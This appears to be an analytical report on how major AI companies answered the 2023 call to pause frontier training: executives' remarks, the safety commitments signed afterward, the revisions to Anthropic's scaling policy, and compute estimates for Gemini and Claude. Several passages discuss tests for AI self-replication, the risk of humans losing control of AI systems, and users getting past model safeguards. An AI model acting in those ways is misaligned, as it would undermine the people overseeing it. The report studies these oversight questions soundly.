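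Hassabis's recollection was published in 2026, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought in March 2023 than a statement from that month would be. He had three years to refine his reasons, and by then he was running a much larger laboratory. But the account fits his conduct at the time, since he signed the May statement, which did not call for a pause. He told Mallaby that he had thought long and hard before signing even that one, and would have liked it to include a sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk.

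By July 2026 Hassabis was willing to consider some kind of halt. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported his proposal that the United States set up a standards body, that developers share new models with it 30 days before launch, and that the leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown if major risks emerged. The standards body would partly answer his question about who would do the monitoring. But an American body would not cover Chinese laboratories, and their absence had been one of his objections to the pause in 2023.

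### Anthropic

Anthropic replied sooner than Google or Microsoft, though the reply came from a company spokesperson and not from Amodei. In Fortune's story of 29 March, the spokesperson welcomed the debate about how to make AI development safer but did not say whether Anthropic would stop training.

Mallaby names Amodei and Altman among the laboratory leaders who refused to sign the letter. In that passage he reports Hassabis's reasons at length but gives none for Amodei.

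Amodei's best-known public statement that year was his testimony on 25 July 2023 to the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May. He testified alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had advised the institute on the letter. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He proposed that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to trained models, and require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests during development and before release. He also proposed that the government fund research on how to test models, because existing methods were poor.

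None of Amodei's three proposals is a pause. The testing proposal comes closest, because the law could in principle stop a company from further developing a model that failed a test, which would be a conditional pause. But Amodei was describing rules that Congress might write for future models, while the letter asked laboratories to act immediately. Someone could support all his proposals and either sign the letter, as the presence of Bengio and Russell, who both signed it, on the same panel suggests, or reject it.

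Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, spoke a week earlier, on 18 July, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. He argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone and needed to build their own ability to test these systems. Like Pichai, Clark thought governments had to be involved, but he did not apply this argument to a halt in training.

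Anthropic's leaders said little about the letter in these settings. Fortune reported that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, signed the May statement. Her signature is evidence that she considered extinction from AI a serious risk, but not of what she thought about pausing AI development.

Clark returned to the subject in 2026 in a company post about a possible pause in AI development, written with Marina Favaro, the head of Anthropic's research institute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that they discussed the danger of humans losing control of AI systems and said a pause would, among other things, help "societal structures". The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to give institutions time to prepare. The post doesn't establish what Clark believed in 2023, when AI systems were far weaker, but by 2026 at least one of Anthropic's founders was prepared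 to discuss openly what a pause would be for.

### Microsoft

Microsoft declined to comment when Mollman asked about the letter on 31 March. In an interview with the TIME correspondent Alana Semuels on 8 May, Nadella discussed calls to stop AI. At the time, Microsoft was releasing Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook, to more customers.

In *Microsoft’s CEO Responds to Concerns About AI*, Semuels (2023) reports Nadella's view that anyone who asks companies to halt their AI work is, to some extent, asking them to give up on growth. He called technology that helps people gain knowledge and do science "core to enlightenment". To say that "now is the time to stop", he added, "doesn't seem the right approach". Semuels does not print the question that led to the remark. Much earlier in the article, she describes the pause letter and, in the same paragraph, an essay that TIME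 published on the same day as the letter, in which Yudkowsky urged the laboratories to shut down their research entirely. She then writes that Nadella is not worried.

Unlike Pichai, who thought a pause impractical, Nadella thought stopping would be wrong even if companies could manage it, because people would lose something valuable. He hoped AI would restore the economic growth of the early twentieth century and spread it more evenly. He expected the world to be able to employ a billion professional software developers, about ten times the current number, because people could program by describing what they wanted. He accepted that jobs might disappear and that AI systems might absorb human biases. His proposed test was whether the benefits far outweigh the consequences for society.

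The institute had asked for much less than a stop to AI. Copilot ran on existing models, so Microsoft could have sold it throughout the six-month pause without breaching the letter's terms. Nadella's argument about lost growth applies fully to the shutdown Yudkowsky proposed. It applies to a six-month delay in the next generation of models only to the extent that the delay would have postponed that growth, and Nadella gave no estimate of that.

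Nadella also talked about governments in a seven-minute video that accompanies the article. The editors removed the questions, and the transcript is a rough computer-generated one. He distinguished between the effects of AI that people already use and the problem of keeping intelligent systems under control and in line with human values. He said that both deserved robust discussion and that in the end regulators and governments would have to make these decisions. He did not mention a pause, and without the question it is unclear which decisions he had in mind, though he may have meant that governments should decide whether to pause.

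Pichai and Nadella both deferred to governments, but Semuels reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied to keep general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, outside the European Union's planned AI Act. Nadella told her that he was not familiar with what Microsoft might be doing there and that the company would work within whatever law Europe adopted. A company can sincerely want governments to decide and still press them to decide in its favour, but the lobbying is a reason to treat the executives' deference with some caution.

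Elsewhere in the video, Nadella said that Microsoft limited who could use its synthetic voice technology, even though no law yet required this. He thought that makers of such technology should take responsibility before regulation arrives. Pichai had said that one company holding back on training alone would achieve little. Microsoft was also acting alone, but it was restricting the use of a finished product, so it kept the technology and most of the revenue.

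Nadella's printed answers do not make clear whether Microsoft would have supported a pause by OpenAI. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI and depended on its models for Bing and Copilot. A pause would also have delayed Microsoft's next products, and an investor of that size could presumably have pushed OpenAI for or against one.

### Meta

Yann LeCun denied on Twitter that he had signed the letter and said he disagreed with its premise. In an online discussion with Andrew Ng on 7 April, he argued that governments should regulate AI products but not research, because slowing research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer.

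Zuckerberg was much less direct. His longest discussion of AI risk in this period was in the *Mark Zuckerberg* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2023. Fridman had asked Altman about the letter by name at MIT in April, but he asked Zuckerberg whether he shared Yudkowsky's worries about existential risk, alignment and the technology "getting out of hand". Neither man mentioned the letter in this exchange. The episode outline on the podcast's official page has chapters on open source, existential risk and the timeline for artificial general intelligence, but none on pausing.

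Zuckerberg said that when a number of serious people raise such a grave concern about your work, you have to think about it. He had done so and concluded, for the time being, that nobody working on current systems could think they were close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He worried that people might concentrate on remote dangers and neglect certain ones, such as fraud and scams. He had spent most of his time on those near-term harms since realising that Meta's models were far too small to raise the larger concern.

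Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists with no stake in Meta, had made part of this argument in March. They objected that the letter focused on speculative threats and proposed nothing to address the harms of existing AI, as Meyer reported. But the two concerns need not conflict. A company that stopped a training run would have had more staff to work on fraud, and the institute had asked for research on making existing systems more accurate and robust.

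Zuckerberg then distinguished intelligence from autonomy, which he thought people wrongly ran together. He compared an AI system to the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, which in his account serves the simple impulses of older parts of the brain and has no will of its own. An extremely intelligent system might likewise remain a tool, whereas a simple, unintelligent computer virus does great harm because it spreads by itself. He said policymakers should therefore concentrate on governing autonomy, and should do so before developers build systems that can make many decisions on their own or pursue goals.

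If Zuckerberg is right, the letter limited the wrong thing. Capping the scale of training restrains how capable a model becomes, but not how much power someone later gives it to act. This is a serious objection, though Zuckerberg did not direct it at the letter. It is close to Altman's earlier complaint at MIT that the letter ignored the safety of products built on GPT-4.

He also did not explain how Meta could apply his principle. In February 2023 Meta had given researchers access to Llama, its language model, under a licence that barred commercial use. The model soon spread beyond them. As Zuckerberg said, "it did leave the building". Once people can download a model's parameters, they can connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and Meta cannot prevent this. By the time he spoke, other developers had built Auto-GPT, the program Marcus had described to the Senate, on top of OpenAI's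 models.

The size of Llama was central to Zuckerberg's case. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, and he said his understanding was that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM each had about ten times as many. Google had published a figure of 540 billion for PaLM, a little over eight times Llama's. OpenAI had not published a figure for GPT-4, and Zuckerberg acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew its exact specifications.

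The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure for this purpose. The computation in a training run depends on how much text a developer feeds through the model as well as on its number of parameters, so a small model trained for longer can overtake a larger one. Zuckerberg made a similar point when he said that Llama performed well for its size.

Even so, if Zuckerberg's comparison was roughly right, Meta could have promised to follow the letter until September without giving up much, because the letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Llama was well below that level. Such a promise would have put pressure on OpenAI and Google. Nothing in his reply to Fridman suggests that he had considered it.

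He said more than the others about his company's next model. He told Fridman that Meta was working on a successor to Llama, training it on more data and adding up-to-date safety precautions. He would not say how Meta would release it. This work was under way in the middle of the six-month pause the letter had asked for, but it would have conflicted with the letter only if the new model was to be more powerful than GPT-4.

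Zuckerberg argued that releasing models openly was clearly beneficial at that stage, because outside scrutiny finds flaws and because a few companies should not control the technology, but he reserved the right to change his mind. He said the question would become harder closer to superintelligence, and he had not decided what Meta would do then. He expected people to have time to debate it.

Zuckerberg's position is conditional, like Altman's, and has a similar weakness. He did not say how Meta would know it was "a couple of steps" from superintelligence. A few minutes later he told Fridman that one or two more breakthroughs might produce something "truly crazy", or that the next one might take five, ten or fifteen years, and that the uncertainty was very wide after the past year's advance. Because he is so uncertain about the next step, he is poorly placed to promise that there will be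 time for a debate before it.

### What the interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good evidence of the reasons executives were willing to defend in public. Pichai's answer is more reliable evidence than Nadella's. Hard Fork's listeners can hear Pichai tell Roose that an email to his engineers would mean little if other companies carried on. They can also hear the question, and the hosts pressing him when he did not address it. TIME's readers have only a few of Nadella's sentences, selected by an editor and printed without the questions. Hassabis's reasons come from a long series of conversations but did not reach the public until three years later. The Toronto summary that wrongly described him as a signatory shows why a speaker's own words are better evidence than someone else's account of them.

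An executive's silence is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the questions. Zuckerberg's answer to Fridman does not mention the letter, but that is not evidence that he was avoiding it. He may have had a settled opinion that Fridman did not ask for. Pichai's reluctance to say yes or no reveals more, since Roose gave him two chances.

Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg each gave a reason that suited his company's position. Pichai, who was trying to catch up with OpenAI, talked about rivals who would not stop; Nadella, who was selling an AI assistant to offices, talked about growth; and Zuckerberg, who was giving away a smaller model, talked about how small it was. These reasons are not necessarily false, since people often sincerely believe what suits them. But all three would probably have given the same answers if their real concern had been market share, so the interviews don't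 show whether it was.

Tim Hwang, the head of the data company FiscalNote, which was connecting its information to ChatGPT, told Meyer that the letter's concerns were valid. But he pointed to an arms race worth tens of billions of dollars and said it was somewhat impractical to tell a whole industry to stop making money. No chief executive at the four companies put it that way in the interviews described here, though Pichai came closest when he talked about others who would not stop.

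Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He said that executives had not halted their work because competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom". This explanation is plausible and matches Pichai's. It also favours Tegmark's side, because it implies that the executives had no good argument against him and only lacked a way to act together. It does not account for the objections of Nadella and LeCun, who both thought that stopping was itself a mistake.

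These interviews also don't show what the companies were training. Pichai's hosts asked what Google would do, not what it was already doing. Nadella talked about products, and Zuckerberg mentioned the next Llama without giving its scale. None of them made a denial comparable to Altman's about GPT-5, which gave outsiders a specific claim to test. Evidence of what the companies were training has to come from documents about the models.

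The table lists the remarks by how directly they respond to the letter's request. "General" means the speaker discussed AI risk or regulation without addressing a pause in training.

| Company | Speaker | Directness | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Pichai, 31 March 2023 | Direct, though he neither accepted nor refused outright | No pause can work unless other developers join and governments take part |
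| Google | Hassabis, May and October 2023 | General | None about a pause; he urged caution and international oversight |
| Google | Hassabis, in a book published in 2026 | Direct, but looking back | Six months would not help, others would continue, and nobody could monitor it |
| Anthropic | Spokesperson, 29 March 2023 | About the letter, with no position on its request | None |
| Anthropic | Amodei, 25 July 2023 | General | None about a pause; he proposed mandatory safety tests |
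| Anthropic | Clark, 18 July 2023 | General | None about a pause; he wanted governments able to test AI |
| Microsoft | Nadella, 8 May 2023 | Partial: he rejected calls to stop AI, which go further than the letter | Stopping would sacrifice knowledge and economic growth |
| Meta | LeCun, March and April 2023 | Direct refusal | The premise is wrong, and governments should regulate products, not research |
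| Meta | Zuckerberg, June 2023 | General | None about a pause; current models are far from superintelligence, and autonomy is what needs governing |

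## What the companies signed and published instead of pausing

While their leaders were declining to pause, the five companies signed or published, in various combinations, six documents about AI safety. The first appeared on 5 April 2023, a week after the letter became public, and the last on 19 September, three days before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. Because the wording of a published document is fixed, it is easier than an interview answer to compare with what the company later did.

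### OpenAI's two posts, April and May

The first was a company post, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). OpenAI said it would be "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of more capable models". This covered creation as well as deployment, whereas most of what OpenAI's leaders said that spring concerned testing before release. But the company named no threshold, date or measure of caution, so nobody could show that it had broken its word. Under this report's definitions, the post was a statement of plans.

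OpenAI also argued against halting in the post, writing that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, which follow instructions better and are easier to steer, and that safety and capabilities should advance together. This is a good reason to study the strongest model available, and the letter left OpenAI free to study GPT-4. The argument counts against a six-month pause only if OpenAI would have run out of things to learn from GPT-4 by September, which seems unlikely.

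Altman signed the second post, "Governance of superintelligence", with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It came out on 22 May, six days after the Senate hearing. They thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the most advanced projects and require audits.

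This was the closest OpenAI came in 2023 to the oversight the letter called for, but the founders meant it for future systems and promised nothing in the meantime. They also argued that superintelligence would be nearly impossible to stop, because the benefits are so large, the costs keep falling and so many people are working on it. According to The Decoder's summary, they thought a halt would take a "global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail. Like Hassabis's later point about a ten-year moratorium, this is an argument against a halt much longer than six months. An agency able to inspect every advanced project could presumably also check whether those projects had stopped.

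### The extinction statement of 30 May

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but Nadella, Zuckerberg and Pichai did not. Other executives from Microsoft and Google were among the first signatories, though nobody from Meta's leadership was. The names are more reliable than the pause letter's early ones because staff confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

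Three leaders who had declined to sign the pause letter signed a statement about extinction some nine weeks after the letter appeared. They could do so because the statement required only a belief that the danger was real and deserved attention, whereas a laboratory head who signed the letter in good faith had to be willing to stop training. The Center said it wanted the statement to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the worst risks seriously. The statement asked nobody to do anything in particular, and "mitigating" could mean a pause, a licensing law, more safety research, or a careful company staying ahead of careless ones. Bengio, who wanted a pause, signed both texts.

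So the two decisions are consistent. Hassabis's later account fits this reading, since he doubted the letter's remedy but not the danger. A less flattering reading is that signing required nothing of the executives and made them look responsible and their products look momentous. We can't tell from the signatures which reading is right, because both motives would have led the executives to sign. But signing did put three chief executives on record in 2023 as taking the danger seriously. Since they ranked it with nuclear war, they can fairly be asked what they are doing about it.

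### The White House and the Frontier Model Forum, July

All five companies signed the next document. On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Of the chief executives considered here, only Amodei represented a company at the White House that day. Yao (2023), in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*, identifies the other representatives as Brockman for OpenAI, Brad Smith for Microsoft, Kent Walker for Google and Nick Clegg for Meta. Who attended matters little, since the companies made the promises, not the individuals.

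The companies made eight commitments to the White House, including internal and external security testing before release. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, described them as non-binding. They covered generative models more powerful than the current industry frontier, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. GPT-4 was at or near that frontier, so the threshold was roughly the same as the letter's. The letter asked companies to stop training models above that threshold, whereas the commitments let them train any model and test it before release.

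Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practices. Their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) invited other frontier developers to join. Meta, Amazon and Inflection were not founding members, although all three had been at the White House the same week. Meta and Amazon joined in May 2024.

The Forum gave rivals a place to write the shared protocols the letter had asked for, but it offered an advisory board to guide its priorities instead of outside auditors. Confino's (2023) Fortune article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*, stressed the founders' interest in shaping new regulation. The Forum could serve both purposes, but membership placed no limit on training.

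### Anthropic's promise to stop

Only one of the six documents, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a promise to halt training. The first version of this self-imposed policy, in force from 19 September, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures (Anthropic, 2023). A footnote defined scaling as any broad increase in capabilities, through more compute or better algorithms. The Future of Life Institute's suggested compute threshold would not have covered increases from better algorithms.

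The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but pose no significant risk of catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost could make it either substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or achieve a 50% success rate on tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication.

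Anthropic would test for these signs after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computation, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin, so that a model should not become dangerous between two tests. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's security was ready, training would continue under that security. Otherwise, training would stop while staff checked whether the warning was false. If it was false, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If it was real, the company had to define the next level and put its containment measures in place. If a model had already gone past the level, the company would lock down its parameters and consider deleting them.

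To end a pause at ASL-3, Anthropic mainly had to protect the model from theft, making it unlikely that criminals could steal it and expensive for a state to do so. It also had to write down the warning signs for ASL-4. Proving a model safe for users was a separate requirement for deployment. A company that prepared early might therefore never have to pause. Anthropic intended this, and wrote in its launch post that the system would reward it for solving safety problems by letting it scale further.

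This was a written list of danger signs, something Altman had not given the Senate in May. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But the company ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its board could amend the rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

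### The six documents against the letter's demands

| Document, 2023 | Halt to training | Public verification | All key actors | Protocols audited by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety post, 5 April | No | No | One company | No |
| "Governance of superintelligence", 22 May | No; suggested a future limit on growth | Proposed for a future agency | Proposed for the most advanced projects | Proposed for the same agency |
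| Extinction statement, 30 May | No | No | Three of the five chief executives | No |
| White House commitments, 21 July | No | No inspection scheme | All five companies, but no Chinese ones | Outside testing before release, with no auditor named |
| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | No | No | Four of the five companies | No |
| Anthropic's policy, 19 September | Only if a model trips a test before security is ready | Published rules and some results, with no outside check | One company | Outside experts test models, but nobody audits compliance |

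No company halted training when any of these documents took effect, and none gave outsiders a way to verify what was running in its data centres. None set up independently audited safety protocols either, though OpenAI's founders described an agency that might one day do so. The White House commitments covered the most companies, with seven agreeing to test their products. The strongest promise came from a single company, which agreed in a separate document to stop training in some circumstances.

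### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

For two years Anthropic loosened its policy's procedures but kept the promise. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that under the first version it finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin, stretched the testing interval from three months to six, and turned the self-replication trigger into a checkpoint for further study. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, dropped the commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below.

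In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. The timing looks convenient. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. The company judged its measures ready, so moving to ASL-3 caused no pause. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

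That changed on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. Pichai and Hassabis made much the same argument about the pause letter.

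Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends on its competitors. The company says it will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automating AI research and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety, until its own protections match theirs. If several laboratories are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation the companies described in 2023, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Since version 3.1, in April 2026, the policy has also stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which adds no commitment.

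In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The policy's first version allowed amendments, so in a narrow sense the company followed its rules. But the exception it had reserved in 2023 was for an imminent global catastrophe, and in 2026 Anthropic justified the rewrite by a situation that, by its own account, "has not yet arisen". Readers who had taken the 2023 clause as a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did had good reason to feel misled. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", while arguing for a slower pace.

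On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document from the day before, in which the company said its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold does not in itself stop training. It requires outside review when a public risk report on such models leaves out important information, and it may trigger the two promises to delay.

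Outside scrutiny increased as the promise to pause weakened. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Nobody could have published such an independent judgement in 2023. It still falls short of the public verification the letter called for, because Anthropic could black out confidential material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative.

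### Whether the letter produced any of this

All six documents came after the letter, so it could have influenced them, but the timing doesn't show that it did. OpenAI had already written about outside review and limits on growth in February 2023, so those ideas in its May post did not come from the institute. Its April post came a week after the letter, but also within hours of President Biden's call for developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023). The Biden administration brokered the July commitments, according to Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023).

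Anthropic gave the clearest account of its policy's origins. It credited ARC Evals with the framework behind the policy, along with emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and did not mention the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for signs of self-replication before its release, so work of this kind predated the letter. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a later paper supporting the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps its policy's most notable feature and again described it as a step it was taking unilaterally.

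These acknowledgements are good evidence of where the design came from, but weaker evidence of why Anthropic's board approved it that September, with a pause clause near the front. Six months of public argument about pausing may have made such a clause more attractive or sped up its adoption, but a company that had not signed the letter had little reason to thank its drafters. Drafts, board minutes or the recollections of the people who wrote the policy could show whether the argument had that effect.

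## What training records show for Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

No agreement the companies signed in 2023 required them to report what they were training. The evidence comes from technical reports, launch posts and model cards published by Google, Anthropic and Meta, and from outside researchers' estimates of some figures the companies withheld. Model cards are short documents describing a model's data, intended uses and test results. On this evidence, Google was very probably training a model above the letter's limit during the six-month window. Meta's run was far below the limit, and Microsoft's own known models were tiny. Anthropic published too little to show whether it exceeded the limit.

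### GPT-4 as the yardstick

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI systems, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware OpenAI used and the length of the run. Epoch AI labels the estimate "low-precision".

Epoch AI estimates training compute in three ways. If a developer reveals a model's parameter count and the amount of training text, researchers can calculate the compute almost directly. If they know the hardware and the duration, they can multiply the number of chips by the time and by the speed of each chip, with an allowance for the time chips spend waiting for data. If they have neither, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. When Epoch AI tried this last method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the figure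 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, warns that developers often don't report these details straightforwardly.

Even an exact figure for training compute would not show which of two models is "more powerful", because better data or better methods can make up for fewer operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute in regulation, supports the measure partly because an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. But the paper also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for risk", because some small runs produce worrying models and some large ones do not.

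This problem grows with time. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, though the Claude models are far more capable. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Similarly, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

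One cause is the growth of reinforcement learning. At the scales developers have used so far, an operation used to teach a model to reason has added much more capability than one used to predict text, so a single total of training operations can understate what a model can do, as Epoch AI has argued. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's curve, but pointed out drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning.

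These difficulties matter less for the models of 2023, because they were built around the same time and their developers used most of the compute on predicting text. Compute is therefore a good guide to large differences between them, such as a factor of 25, but a poor guide to differences of a factor of two. Test scores are a second check.

### Google

At its developer conference on 10 May 2023, 49 days after the date on the letter, Google presented a finished language model, PaLM 2, which powered more than 25 products and features announced that day. In its summary of Pichai's keynote, Google also mentioned "our next-generation foundation model, Gemini, which is still in training".

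This is the most direct evidence about the four companies' training. Google was describing its own work in the present tense, and it released the model in December. Google did not say when the run had started, but the date makes little difference to whether it paused. If the run began before 22 March, Google did not stop it "immediately", as the letter asked. If it began later, Google started a new run during the proposed pause. Pichai had not mentioned the run when the Hard Fork hosts asked him about a pause 40 days before Google's statement.

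PaLM 2 itself probably did not breach the proposed pause. Google's research leaders Manyika and Dean (2023), in *Google Research at I/O 2023*, attributed it partly to "compute-optimal scaling", which means choosing a model's size and the amount of its training text together to get the most capability from a given amount of compute. Google gave no compute figure, but PaLM 2 is not among the 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, so it probably used less than half as much compute as GPT-4. It also scored well below GPT-4 on broad tests. PaLM 2 was a finished product in May, so most or all of its training was presumably done before the letter appeared, and Google could have launched it while observing a pause.

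It is harder to tell whether Gemini was above the limit, because "Gemini" is a family of models. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) describes three sizes: Ultra, the most capable; Pro, which needed a fraction of Ultra's resources and took a matter of weeks to pre-train; and Nano, for phones and other devices. Google did not say in May which size it was training. A pause would have affected only Ultra. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Pro scored 71.8% under the standard method, close to the older GPT-3.5 (70%) and far below GPT-4 (86.4%).

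Google also withheld Ultra's compute. It said it had trained Ultra on a large fleet of its TPUv4 chips across several data centres, a "significant increase in scale" over PaLM 2. It expected rare hardware faults that silently corrupt calculations to affect training every week or two, which suggests the run lasted at least several weeks. Epoch AI used public information about the hardware and Ultra's test scores to estimate its training compute at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4.

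That ratio is only slightly larger than the average error of the score-based method, and both figures are imprecise. If the estimate for Ultra were 2.2 times too high, Ultra would have used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, barely more than GPT-4. The compute estimates make it likely, but do not prove, that Ultra crossed the line.

The Gemini Team compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on nine text benchmarks and reported a higher headline score for Ultra on eight. The exception was HellaSwag, a test of common sense, on which GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Ultra 87.8%. Ultra led narrowly on competition mathematics, with 53.2% against 52.9%, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks, with 83.6% against 83.1%. Its lead was wider on writing short Python programs, with 74.4% against 67.0%.

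Ultra's best-known result depends on how Google ran the test. Google announced that Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU, above the 89.8% that the test's makers give for human experts. To get this score, Ultra wrote out 32 reasoned attempts at each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it gave a single direct answer. GPT-4 scored 87.29% by the same procedure. Under the standard method, in which a model sees five sample questions with answers and then responds once, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. Google chose the tests and ran them on its own model and, in several cases, on its rival's, so close results deserve some caution.

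The evidence supports calling Ultra somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, at least by the end of 2023. It is less clear whether Google would have known this in May, because it could predict the scale of its own training run but did not know the scale of OpenAI's. Still, Google plainly meant to surpass existing models, and a company that took the letter seriously would have had to stop Ultra or keep it small.

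Gemini is also evidence against the complaint that the letter's threshold singled out OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders were denying that they had a GPT-5 run in progress while Google was announcing that it had a next-generation model in training. Judging by the public record, Google had more training to pause than OpenAI did.

### Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, in the middle of the window. Neither its launch post, Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), nor later reporting gives training dates or compute. The closest evidence of when it was trained is the age of its training data, which included information from 2022 and early 2023, according to SiliconANGLE. The programmer Simon Willison noted, without specifying the version, that Claude's data ran to December 2022, with some knowledge of events in early 2023.

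A data cutoff shows the earliest time a training run could have ended. Anthropic could not have finished pre-training Claude 2, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, until it had collected the last of that text. Pre-training could then have ended by March or continued into the spring. Fine-tuning probably went on longer, but the letter allowed that.

Claude 2 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4, since it is missing from the list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its absence is weaker evidence than it is for Google's models, because Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases by seven developers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, but examined those of other developers, including Anthropic, only briefly.

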